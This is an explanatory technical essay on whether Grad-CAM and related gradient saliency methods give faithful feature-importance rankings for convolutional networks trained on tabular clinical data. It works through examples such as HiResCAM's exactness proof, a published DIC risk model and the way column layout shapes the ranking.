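# Grad-CAM and other gradient saliency methods on tabular clinical models, and whether their feature importance is faithful

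## Clinical tables, convolutional networks and what makes an explanation faithful

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM) is a technique for showing which regions of an image mattered to a convolutional neural network (a type of model common in image recognition) when it classified the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for photographs, where it produces a coarse heatmap over the picture. Researchers have since applied it to health records, where the input is a set of laboratory values and diagnoses, and readers treat the heatmap as a ranking of clinical variables, with creatinine first and age second, for example. Grad-CAM is one of several gradient saliency methods, which score parts of the input using derivatives of the model's output. A ranking from such a method can be medically plausible even if it doesn't reflect how the model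 uses the variables.

### One patient as a row of numbers

A tabular clinical model takes a row of variables for each patient and returns a prediction, usually of risk. For example, a hypothetical patient's row might have six columns.

| Variable | In the record | Given to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 74 years | 1.2 |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | 1.5 mg/dL | 0.5 |
| Potassium | 4.0 mmol/L | −0.4 |
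| C-reactive protein (inflammation) | not measured | 0 |
| Diabetes code | present | 1 |
| Heart failure code | absent | 0 |

The right-hand column gives each measurement in standard deviations from the cohort average and replaces the missing value with the average, which is zero on this scale. The model might use this row to compute a 23% risk of death within a year.

Gaps like the one in the fourth row are normal. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, rather than a convolutional network, to predict 162 diagnoses from age and 39 routine blood measurements in 3,905 cancer patients. Only 43.1% of the entries in their final dataset were real observations, and a second model filled in the rest. Creatinine was present 86% of the time, but differential blood counts only about 12%. An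 attribution computed on such a table can assign importance to a filled-in value.

The gaps are also informative, because a clinician had a reason to order or skip each test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. The mere presence of an order was associated with survival for 233 of the tests. They also compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

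A more basic difference is that the columns of a patient table, unlike the pixels of an image, have no natural order. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. In an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, neighbouring samples are moments apart, and shuffling them destroys the trace. In a patient table, potassium is next to creatinine only because someone arranged the columns that way. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues, 2026) counts structured health records among the data that lack intrinsic spatial organisation. The columns also mix types and scales, as *Tab2Visual* (2025) points out, and they tend to depend on each other more weakly than pixels do. Repeated blood tests are an intermediate case because they have a natural order in time but not across analytes.

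### What a convolutional network does with the row

*Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) describes these networks as models for data with a grid pattern. Their basic part is a filter, or kernel, which is a small array of weights that slides across the input. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces its own grid of these sums, called a feature map.

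Suppose a filter with the weights 1, 0.5 and −1 slides along the six values above. At the first position, it covers age, creatinine and potassium and gives 1.2 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 1.85. The next three positions give 0.3, −1.4 and 0.5. Most networks then set negative values to zero, which leaves 1.85, 0.3, 0 and 0.5. The receptive field of a position is the set of input cells that can affect it, so the first position's receptive field is age, creatinine and potassium. A second filter of width three on top of this one would draw on five columns at each position. Receptive fields widen with depth, and a position deep in the network may depend on most of the row.

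Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, here 0.66. In the simplest design, a final layer multiplies these means by weights and adds them up to get the class score, the network's raw output for one outcome before it becomes a probability. A class score of −1.2 corresponds to the 23% risk. Because the score is a weighted sum of averages, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) could apply the same weights to the feature maps themselves to find which positions contributed to the score. Grad-CAM extends this method to networks with other final layers by deriving the weights from gradients.

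A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Training adjusts a model's weights using the gradient of its error with respect to those weights. Saliency methods keep the weights fixed and take the gradient of the class score with respect to the input variables or, in Grad-CAM, the feature maps.

Swapping the creatinine and potassium columns changes the same filter's outputs to 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 and lowers their mean from 0.66 to 0.25, even though the patient's data are the same. *DeepInsight* (Sharma, Vans and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with random forests, which combine many decision trees and do not depend on the order of the columns.

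Sharma and colleagues give several reasons for using a convolutional network on tabular data. The network derives its own features from raw values, needs fewer parameters because one filter serves every position, and evaluates neighbouring variables together, so that several weak signals can add up. Their method places similar variables close together in an artificial image before training. It averaged 95% accuracy over five datasets, against 86% for a random forest. However, the datasets covered gene expression, vowels, text and two artificial problems, and none was a table of routine laboratory values.

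Mostafa and colleagues let the network learn the positions during training. Using 4,000 gene measurements from blood samples, it distinguished cancer patients from healthy people with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for TabM, a recent neural network for tables, and 91.2% for the tree ensemble XGBoost. Its lead over TabM was larger for classifying cancer subtypes, at 80.7% against 78.6%. The case for this approach looks weaker with thirty blood values and a few diagnosis codes than with thousands of correlated genes, and *Tab2Visual* itself acknowledges that deep networks often perform worse than tree ensembles on tables.

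### Attribution, and a model where the answer is known

Feature attribution gives each input variable a score meant to measure how much it contributed to a model's prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses a critical-care model to distinguish local from global methods. A local method scores age differently for each patient, while a global method gives age one score for the whole model. Many global rankings come from averaging local scores over a cohort.

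A linear risk score is the standard case, because anyone can read the contributions off the formula. Let

score = −6.7 + 0.05 × age + 0.8 × creatinine + 0.6 × diabetes.

The patient above again gets −1.2, a risk of 23%.

| Variable | Weight | Patient's value | Weight × value | Cohort average | Weight × (value − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 | 74 | 3.70 | 62 | 0.60 |
| Creatinine | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
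| Diabetes | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Multiplying each weight by its value splits the score exactly, since the three products add up to 5.5 and the constant brings the total to −1.2. The last column splits the difference between this patient's score and an average patient's. SHAP is a family of attributions that average a variable's effect over many combinations of the other variables. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that one version of SHAP computes this same split for a linear model. Creatinine ranks second in the first split and last in the other. The weights alone, which are also the gradients, rank creatinine first and age last, only because a year is a small unit.

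So even a fully transparent linear model yields three feature rankings, each correct for a different question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the general point that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a score has meaning only relative to choices such as the reference patient. Linear models are still useful for testing attribution methods, because the correct answer is known once the question is fixed. A method that gets it wrong on a linear model deserves little trust on a deep network.

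### What the model uses, what predicts, what causes

People who read "creatinine is important" tend to take it to mean that the model uses creatinine, that creatinine carries information about the outcome, and that kidney trouble causes the outcome. Even in linear models, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in a US health survey from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. The version of SHAP that breaks the correlations between variables assigned body mass index a score of zero. A second version, which preserves the correlations, assigned it a positive score because it varies with variables that are in the model. Zero is correct for the model, but the positive score reflects the data and is more useful for some purposes. In a simulation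 where 40 of 1,000 genes were causal, the second version recovered more of the causal genes from a sparse linear model.

A model can also put weight on a variable that has no relation to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to subtract the part of blood pressure that age accounts for. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. In the simplest case, one feature contains the outcome plus noise of standard deviation s₁, and a second contains only noise, of standard deviation s₂, with correlation c between the two noises. The best linear model gives the second feature −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the uninformative feature gets 2.4 times the weight of the informative one, with the opposite sign. *Theoretical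 Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns that readers take a large score to mean that a feature is statistically associated with the outcome, which in this case it is not.

Haufe and colleagues also question the phrase "uses a feature". When the correction for age is perfect, the model's output is statistically independent of age. If the patient grew older, blood pressure would rise too and the output would not change. However, the output does change if only the age value in the table is edited. Faithfulness concerns the model's computation, so the effect of editing age alone is what matters here.

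Causal conclusions are even harder to justify. Sarpong and Commey note that all gradient-based methods compute associations relative to a reference, and that a causal reading needs assumptions about how the data arose. For example, an order for a blood test may predict death very well, but cancelling the order would not save the patient.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not enough for most of what people want from explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding targets for treatment. Chen and colleagues hold that fidelity to the model is the right aim when the goal is to explain the model itself. The two positions are compatible, since a feature ranking must be faithful to support conclusions about the model, but even a faithful ranking supports none about the disease.

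### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Most later work relies on this distinction.

Suppose a sepsis model has two inputs, the blood lactate result and a flag for whether the test was ordered at night, and training gives them weights of 0 and 2. An explanation that ranks lactate first would convince most intensive-care physicians, because high lactate is a recognised danger sign, but it would be false. An explanation that ranks the night flag first and gives lactate no importance would look like a software error, yet it would describe the model exactly. The Boston findings on the timing of tests make such a model plausible.

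The first explanation is more dangerous for the physician because it hides the model's dependence on hospital routine. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same argument about a judge who receives a risk prediction for a defendant. They say that an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. By this standard, a clinician's approval of a ranking, or the ranking's overlap with published risk factors, is evidence only that the ranking is plausible.

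Jacovi and Goldberg add two qualifications. First, a list of separate scores assumes that the inputs contribute independently, which is true of the linear score above but often false in a deep network. If high creatinine raises the risk only in diabetics, for example, there is no obviously right way to divide the credit between creatinine and diabetes. Second, because any explanation simplifies, they want faithfulness measured by degree, for a given model and given kinds of input, rather than as a yes or no.

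### Evidence and the reading of it

In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) offer a way to locate where an explanation goes wrong. They define evidence as objective information from the model (its weights, gradients and intermediate values) and interpretation as the meaning a person gives to that evidence. An explanation is the two together. A correctly computed gradient is just a number, so only its interpretation can be faithful or unfaithful.

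Some networks combine parts of their input using numbers called attention weights. Researchers long read these weights as the importance of each part, but Rizzo and colleagues report that later studies disproved that reading. The weights themselves were still sound evidence, since the network does compute with them.

They also ask how much of the model a piece of evidence covers. The weights of a linear model cover all of it, and when the variables are normalised, the usual reading of a larger weight as a larger contribution is faithful. Grad-CAM's evidence comes from the feature maps of one convolutional layer and the gradients at that layer, and high values are interpreted as marking the parts of the input that influenced the prediction most. Applying this interpretation to a patient table also assumes that a position in a feature map corresponds to a cell of the input, that the cell represents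 a clinical variable, and that an average over many patients reflects the variable's importance to the model. Any of these assumptions can fail even when the gradients are correct. For Grad-CAM, and for gradient methods that score the variables directly without feature maps, the question is how closely the final ranking matches what the model computes from the record, and when a reader can rely on it.

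## How Grad-CAM computes importance and what its averaging step loses

Grad-CAM explains one prediction for one patient at a time. Selvaraju and colleagues designed each step of the calculation for photographs, and some steps have quite different effects on a row of risk factors.

### From the class score to the heatmap

Let y be the class score, Aₖ(p) the value (or activation) of feature map k at position p, and N the number of positions in each map. The calculation has six steps.

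1. Run the network on the patient's data and read off y.
2. Compute the gradient of y at every position of every feature map: gₖ(p) = ∂y/∂Aₖ(p).
3. Average the gradients of each map over its positions to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ gₖ(p).
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the maps: M(p) = Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p).
5. Replace negative values with zero: L(p) = max(0, M(p)).
6. Rescale L to run from 0 to 1 and stretch it to the size of the input.

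Step 1 uses the raw score rather than the probability. In a model with a single output, this choice doesn't affect the ranking for one patient, because starting from the probability q multiplies every gradient by the same factor, q × (1 − q). For the patient with a 23% risk, that factor is 0.18. In a model with two outputs, one for death and one for survival, the risk depends on the difference between the two scores. A variable that raises both scores equally doesn't change the risk, but it can still rank high in a map of either score.

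For step 2, Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between abstract content and spatial detail. Their maps located objects less accurately when computed from shallower layers. In a network applied to a patient table, the last convolutional layer also has the widest receptive fields, which makes it harder to trace a position back to one variable.

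The averaging in step 3 suits objects that can appear anywhere in an image. If a filter responds to pointed ears, the averaged gradient measures whether pointed ears count towards "cat", and the feature map shows where they are. In a patient table, lactate sits in the same column for every patient. The layers after the convolutions can learn that a filter's strong response signals danger in the lactate column but not in the age column. Averaging loses this difference because it gives each filter a single weight for all columns.

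Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values in step 5 because, in a photograph, these probably belong to some other object. Without this step, the error rate in a standard test of object localisation rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. In a risk model, however, a negative value is evidence for a lower risk, such as a young age or normal kidney function. Step 5 sets it to zero, the same value given to a variable the network never uses. Protective factors therefore drop out of the ranking, and a clinician cannot use it to learn why a patient scored low.

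The original paper contains a partial remedy. Selvaraju and colleagues flip the sign of the gradients to highlight regions that count against a class. Doing the same with a risk score would give a second map for protective variables, while leaving out step 5 keeps risk-raising and protective variables in one map. With either method, the signs are no more reliable than the averaged weights used to compute them.

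The rescaling in step 6 makes the heatmap visible over a photograph but discards the size of the values. The top variable gets a 1 whether the network predicts a risk of 2% or 90%. If a study averages the rescaled maps over a cohort, a patient whose score barely responded to any variable counts as much as one whose score responded strongly.

### One weight for three variables

To see what the averaging does, suppose a network has one feature map with three positions, for lactate, age and glucose, and a final layer that multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the products.

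| | Lactate | Age | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Final weight | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| True contribution (activation × weight) | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM (activation × 2/3) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 | −4 |

The class score is 6 + 0 − 4 = 2, plus any constant. Because the score is linear in the activations, the gradient at each position is the final weight there. Grad-CAM averages the three gradients to (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3 and multiplies every activation by that number. Glucose ranks first, even though it lowers the score by 4, and lactate, the only variable that raises the score, ranks second. Age also gets a positive value, although its weight is 0.

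The error at each position is the difference between the local gradient and the average gradient, multiplied by the activation. It is 4.67 for lactate, −0.67 for age and −6.67 for glucose. The error is zero only where the local gradient equals the average or the activation is zero. With several feature maps, the errors add up across maps and may partly cancel, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that they will.

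Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They point out that each weighted map keeps the proportions of the original feature map, and that its pattern of positive and negative values either stays the same or, if the weight is negative, flips as a whole. The gradients may indicate that one position should grow and another should change sign, but averaging them removes that information.

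The failure is worse with slightly different weights. If the weight of glucose were −3, the average would be zero and the heatmap would be blank, even though lactate still adds 6 and glucose now subtracts 12. At −4, the average would be negative, so all three values would be negative and step 5 would erase them. The blank map could suggest that the network found nothing, when lactate and glucose actually have strong opposing effects.

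### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the average. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the maps:

H(p) = Σₖ gₖ(p) Aₖ(p).

They prove that this is exact for one kind of network, where a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a layer gives every position of every feature map its own weight wₖ(p), so the class score is

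y = Σₖ Σₚ wₖ(p) Aₖ(p) + b,

where b is a constant. Differentiating with respect to Aₖ(p) leaves wₖ(p), and therefore gₖ(p) = wₖ(p). Substituting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives H(p) = Σₖ wₖ(p) Aₖ(p), which is the part of the score that comes from position p. Added up over all positions, the map equals y − b. In the example it adds up to 2, as it should, while Grad-CAM's values add up to 4.67.

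Draelos and Carin compare this to regression, where the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ explain a single prediction. HiResCAM does for feature-map positions what the weight × value column did for the linear risk score. Like that column, it measures each contribution from zero, here an activation of zero, rather than from an average patient. Software usually removes negative values afterwards for display, which makes glucose's −4 disappear again, so the map before that step is the useful one for a clinical ranking.

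The proof applies only at the last convolutional layer, and only when a single fully connected layer follows it. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, and that they know of no gradient-based method that has one for every architecture. The guarantee is lost because, with a hidden layer in between, a gradient describes only the slope at this patient's values. Suppose a hidden unit stays at zero until two activations sum to more than 5. If a patient's activations sum to 4, both gradients through that unit are zero, although a moderate rise in either activation would switch it on.

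The other limit, which matters more for tables, is that the proof only covers positions in a feature map. The activation at each position is a nonlinear function of every input cell in its receptive field. For example, position 7 may contribute 6 at the final layer, but that doesn't determine how to divide the 6 among the five or fifty variables that affect position 7.

Draelos and Carin trained two image networks, each with one fully connected layer, to measure how far Grad-CAM departs from the true contributions. They averaged the distance between Grad-CAM's map and the locations the network used over the images in each of 20 object classes, and these averages ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. The distance for HiResCAM was zero, which follows from the proof and is not an independent result.

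In another experiment, 42 online workers compared 250 pairs of heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, and gave 3,750 answers in total. For most classes, they found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, so the less faithful maps looked more plausible. For sofas, for example, they judged Grad-CAM more focused 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%. In two chest CT examples, however, Grad-CAM's maps looked less plausible because they highlighted the heart and the body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs.

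### Networks where the average loses nothing

The averaging step is harmless for the networks that Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), was built for. With global average pooling and one linear layer, the class score is

y = Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σₚ Aₖ(p) + b,

with one weight per feature map, and the CAM heatmap is Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p). Here the gradient is wₖ/N at every position of map k. An average of identical numbers changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give (1/N) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p). That is the CAM heatmap divided by N, and the rescaling in step 6 removes the difference. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, all widely used image networks, among those where the three methods agree at the last convolutional layer.

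Grad-CAM's wrong answer in the three-variable example would be correct for a different network, one that pooled the same feature map to its mean, 2.33, and multiplied the mean by 2. That network's score would be 4.67, and lactate, age and glucose would contribute exactly 1.33, 0.67 and 2.67. Grad-CAM therefore explains the original network as if it treated all positions alike.

Treating all positions alike is reasonable for photographs, where an object can appear anywhere, but it suits a patient table poorly because each position holds a particular variable. After pooling, the final layer cannot give lactate and glucose different weights, so only the network's filters can distinguish them. A designer who wants each variable to have its own weight will put a fully connected layer directly after the convolutions, and this is the case in which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give different results.

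### Importance for positions the network cannot use

Age received a positive value in the example despite its zero weight. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) studied the same effect in images. The researchers trained a classifier after permanently cutting the connections from the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to the rest of the network. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the prediction. The network remained realistic, with the correct label among its top five predictions for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

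They then built two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible strip. Any highlight in the strip is an error. On average, the norm (overall size) of Grad-CAM's values in the strip was 22% to 23% of the norm of the whole heatmap. Six other methods from the same family ranged from 18.5% to 55.8%. HiResCAM scored zero on both sets, because a position without onward connections has a gradient of zero, and zero times any activation is zero. It scored zero even though the network's three fully connected layers put it outside the scope of Draelos and Carin's proof.

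Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simpler network with one convolutional layer, random weights and a linear layer that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image contains anything, including in the ignored half. This effect follows from giving each whole map one weight, so it does not depend on unlucky training. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues offered as evidence of faithfulness a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and the effect of covering patches of a photograph. An overall correlation of that size is compatible with errors of this kind.

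HiResCAM made the opposite mistake in the same experiment. It gave 61% of the image a value of zero, although only 24% was unable to affect the prediction. Its values were correct for the feature-map positions, but simply stretching the map to the size of the image made them wrong for many pixels. Stretching ignores receptive fields, through which the positions just above the cut draw on pixels well below it.

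### Newer variants of the averaging step

Grad-CAM has many successors. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on such methods and found that they share a common form, a weighted sum of feature maps, with the sum's negative values usually removed at the end. Much of the research aims to estimate the weights better. A better estimate cannot solve the problem in the example as long as each map gets a single weight, because no single number can multiply 2, 1 and 4 to give 6, 0 and −4.

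A few recent methods change the averaging. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss geometrically, using a matrix of gradients with one row per position and one column per feature map. Averaging each column keeps only the part of the gradients that is the same at every position. For the gradients 3, 0 and −1, that part is 13% of their squared length (1.33 out of 10), so averaging discards the other 87%.

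They then ask how well a map's weights predict the change in the class score when the activations change slightly. In the worst case, Grad-CAM's weights have at least as much error as the best weights built from a single spatial pattern. The errors are equal only if the dominant pattern in the gradients is uniform, as it is when global average pooling comes next. Their method uses singular value decomposition to estimate the dominant patterns from the gradients and keeps the first one to three. Keeping all the patterns gives HiResCAM, and replacing them with a uniform one gives Grad-CAM.

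Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also measured how much this matters on brain scans and photographs. They deleted pixels in the order each heatmap ranked them and tracked the class score, where a lower average means the heatmap ranked the important pixels higher. HiResCAM scored 0.442 on the scans and 0.341 on the photographs, and Grad-CAM scored 0.465 and 0.361. The differences are in the expected direction but small. The new method did not beat HiResCAM in this test, though it did slightly better on the scans when they restored pixels in order instead of deleting them. They did not test tabular data, where neighbouring positions have less in common and the gradients are less likely to be similar.

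*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) corrects the gradients with a term based on second derivatives. One version, ShapleyCAM, then averages the corrected gradients across positions, as Grad-CAM does, while ShapleyCAM-H keeps them separate for each position, as HiResCAM does. If the network ends in a single linear layer, the second derivatives of the raw score are zero, so the two versions reduce to Grad-CAM and HiResCAM respectively, and the user still has to choose whether to average.

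LayerCAM, an older method, uses the gradient at each position, but only where it is positive. In the example it would give 6, 0 and 0, which is correct for lactate and age but hides the effect of glucose. Another reason for caution is that LayerCAM's maps hardly changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the final classifier's trained weights with random ones (the rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.92, against 0.27 for HiResCAM).

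Some variants of Grad-CAM do not fix this loss. In *CF-CAM*, He, Pan and Yao (2025) group similar feature maps and smooth out noisy gradients within each group, a method they tested on chest X-rays. They still average the smoothed gradients over all positions, so the loss remains. Their last step also makes every weight positive, so a filter whose output lowers the score still adds to the heatmap. With only one feature map, as in the example, the weight is always 1 and glucose again ranks first.

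### A model of disseminated intravascular coagulation

A published clinical model has the same structure as the example with one feature map. In *An interpretable DIC risk prediction model based on convolutional neural networks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained it to predict disseminated intravascular coagulation (DIC), a life-threatening disorder in which clotting spreads through the blood vessels and can damage organs. The data covered 6,631 intensive-care patients at a hospital in Chengdu, China, of whom 1,539 developed DIC. Each record was a grid of 136 variables and up to 953 time steps. The convolutional network reached an AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random patient with DIC above a random patient without it) of 0.986, compared with 0.983 for a recurrent network and 0.851 for XGBoost.

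Yang and colleagues then used Grad-CAM to rank the variables. The top ten were creatine kinase, glucose, aspartate aminotransferase, nucleated red blood cell rate and count, immature granulocyte rate, ALP, β-hydroxybutyric acid, platelet count and immature granulocyte count. (The paper spells out ALP as alpha-fetoprotein, but the abbreviation normally stands for alkaline phosphatase.) They take a higher Grad-CAM value to mean a higher risk of DIC and conclude that the model provides "a faithful visual explanation" of its decisions.

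They had designed the network for this use. Its filters cover three time steps of one variable at a time. Three convolutional layers and a pooling step reduce the time axis to a single point, which leaves 64 values per variable. A fourth convolutional layer, with one filter, combines the 64 values into one and sets negative results to zero. The output is a single feature map with 136 positions, each belonging to exactly one variable. This removes the difficulty with receptive fields, which remains in most other ways of feeding a table to a convolutional network.

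Grad-CAM computes one weight per feature map, so with a single map it multiplies all 136 activations by the same number. If that number is positive, the variables are ranked by their activations, and if it is negative, the heatmap is blank. In the layers after the feature map, one variable can raise the score, another can lower it and a third can have no effect. Grad-CAM averages these differences into a single weight, so they don't affect the order of the variables.

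The activations alone reveal little about a variable's role, because the network applies the same filter to all 136 time series. Before the fully connected part, it cannot distinguish glucose from fibrinogen. Two variables with the same series of numbers would get the same activation and the same Grad-CAM value, even if one drove the prediction and the other had a final weight of zero. In DIC, for instance, a low platelet count is a warning sign, while many other blood values are dangerous when high. The network would most naturally learn such differences in its final weights, which the averaging step discards.

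Creatine kinase may also have reached the top of the list partly because of its unit of measurement. Its values often run to hundreds or thousands of units per litre, which could have raised its importance score if they went into the shared filters unscaled. In their methods section, Yang and colleagues describe how they filled in missing values but mention no step that puts the variables on a common scale.

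The paper's architecture table lists a fully connected layer of size 136 after the last convolutional layer, followed by an output layer of size 2. It is unclear whether the first of these is just the flattened feature map or an extra hidden layer. If it is the feature map, the score is linear in the activations, Grad-CAM's weight is the same for every patient, and Draelos and Carin's proof applies to HiResCAM. If it is a hidden layer, the weight can vary from patient to patient and HiResCAM has no guarantee. Either way, Grad-CAM multiplies all of one patient's activations by one number, so the conclusion holds, though it is deduced from the published table rather than measured on the trained model.

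Despite this deduction, the ten variables may still be important to the model. Some may have both large activations and large weights, and those would rank high under any method. The high AUC cannot identify them, because it measures the model's predictions, which are the same whatever explanation is attached. Clinical judgement cannot identify them either, because it can only assess whether the list is plausible. Thrombin time, fibrinogen and antithrombin III were all in the input and measure clotting more directly than glucose does, but none of them made the top ten. Their inclusion would have made the list more conventional but no more faithful, because the same calculation would have produced it.

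If the network has no hidden layer, an exact ranking of the 136 positions is easy to compute. The risk depends on the difference between the "DIC" and "no DIC" scores, so each variable's contribution is its "DIC" weight minus its "no DIC" weight, multiplied by its activation. Keeping the negative contributions would also show the protective variables.

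## Turning a table into a grid and reading the heatmap back as clinical variables

Applying a convolutional network to patient records requires a layout, a rule that assigns each clinical variable a position in the input. Ranking the variables from a heatmap means applying that rule in reverse. This was easy in the DIC model because each position in the last feature map corresponded to one variable. In most other layouts, a heatmap position depends on several variables, so the ranking reflects the layout as well as how the network uses the variables.

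### Eight variables in a row

The simplest layout is a vector, with the variables in the order of the data file. Rathod, Amrutkar and colleagues (2026), in *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction*, trained a one-dimensional convolutional network on the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which has eight variables for 768 patients. They averaged the network's Grad-CAM maps and took the result to mean that glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age were important.

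In their usual order, the eight variables are pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure, skin thickness, insulin, BMI, pedigree (a score for family history of diabetes) and age. Suppose a network has two convolutional layers, each with one filter of width three, and adds a zero at both ends of the row so that every layer keeps eight positions. The fifth position, which lines up with insulin, draws on skin thickness, insulin and BMI in the first layer and on all five variables from blood pressure to pedigree in the second.

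If every filter weight is 1 and no intermediate sum is negative, the second-layer value at the fifth position is

blood pressure + 2 × skin thickness + 3 × insulin + 2 × BMI + pedigree.

Three of the nine units of weight are on insulin, and the other six are on its neighbours. Here is one hypothetical patient, with values in standard deviations from the average and negative sums set to zero.

| Variable at this position | Patient's value | First layer | Second layer |
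|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Glucose | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Blood pressure | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Skin thickness | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Insulin | 0 (missing, filled in) | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| BMI | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Pedigree | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Age | −1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the network averages this feature map to get its score, Grad-CAM's single weight per map loses no information, and the heatmap is proportional to the second-layer values. Insulin ranks first, although this patient never had an insulin test. BMI accounts for 4 of the 7 units at insulin's position. Replacing the patient's BMI with the average would cut the sum of the map from 30 to 15, while insulin is already at its average and adds nothing to the sum.

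A trained network has many filters with unequal weights, and some may put nearly all their weight on the middle column. How much each variable affects a position depends on these weights, so labeling the fifth position "insulin" is an assumption that someone would have to check for each network.

### How column order gets into the ranking

Suppose the data file had listed insulin first and pregnancies fifth. Both values are average for this patient, so the same filters would produce the same eight numbers, but pregnancies would rank first instead of insulin.

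In practice, researchers would train a new network on the reordered file, which would probably be a different model. A narrow filter can combine glucose with blood pressure in the first layer, but not glucose with age until much deeper. Positions at the ends of the row also have fewer neighbours. With all weights equal to 1, a change in insulin reaches the second layer by nine routes and a change in age by five, so age counts for about half as much before training.

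Bazgir, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of features as images with neighborhood dependencies*, measured how much the arrangement affects accuracy. They predicted whether drugs would work against 17 cancer cell lines, using the same chemical descriptors in several arrangements. Average accuracy was 71.6% with a random arrangement and 75.4% with their own method, REFINED, which puts similar descriptors next to each other. Networks with different accuracy can't be computing the same function, so even a perfectly faithful importance ranking may change with the layout. The experiment did not compare rankings, and only retraining on reordered columns can show how much a particular ranking depends on the column order.

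Clinical studies often leave open how the arrangement of variables in the grid affects the results. In *Deep Learning and Image Generator Health Tabular Data (IGHT)*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2025) predicted five-year survival after colorectal cancer surgery from 25 variables in a 5 × 5 grid. They filled the grid row by row, in the order of the table's columns, and left the effect of the arrangement for future work. Grad-CAM highlighted age, sex, smoking, physical status, liver disease, lung disease and the tumour marker CEA, among others. Most of these are background variables, which come before the surgical and tumour variables in the grid, so they probably sit close together in the upper rows. The network may well use all of them, but if it used only two or three, Grad-CAM could still highlight the others because they are nearby.

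Rathod and colleagues expanded the eight Pima variables to 17 derived ones and then used an algorithm to select which to keep. The neighbours of glucose in their network therefore depend on where the new columns were placed and which ones the algorithm kept.

### Stretching a small heatmap

Many networks shrink their feature maps between layers by pooling, for example by keeping the larger of each pair of neighbouring values. Two such steps reduce a row of eight positions to two. Grad-CAM then computes a heatmap with two values and interpolates it back to eight (upsampling).

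If the two values are 0.2 and 1.0, ordinary linear interpolation gives the eight Pima variables scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Pedigree and age tie for first place, BMI comes third and insulin fourth. The ranking follows the order of the columns because all eight scores are calculated from only two values. Interpolation makes a heatmap over a photograph look naturally smooth, but in a bar chart of clinical variables it makes the scores look like eight separate measurements.

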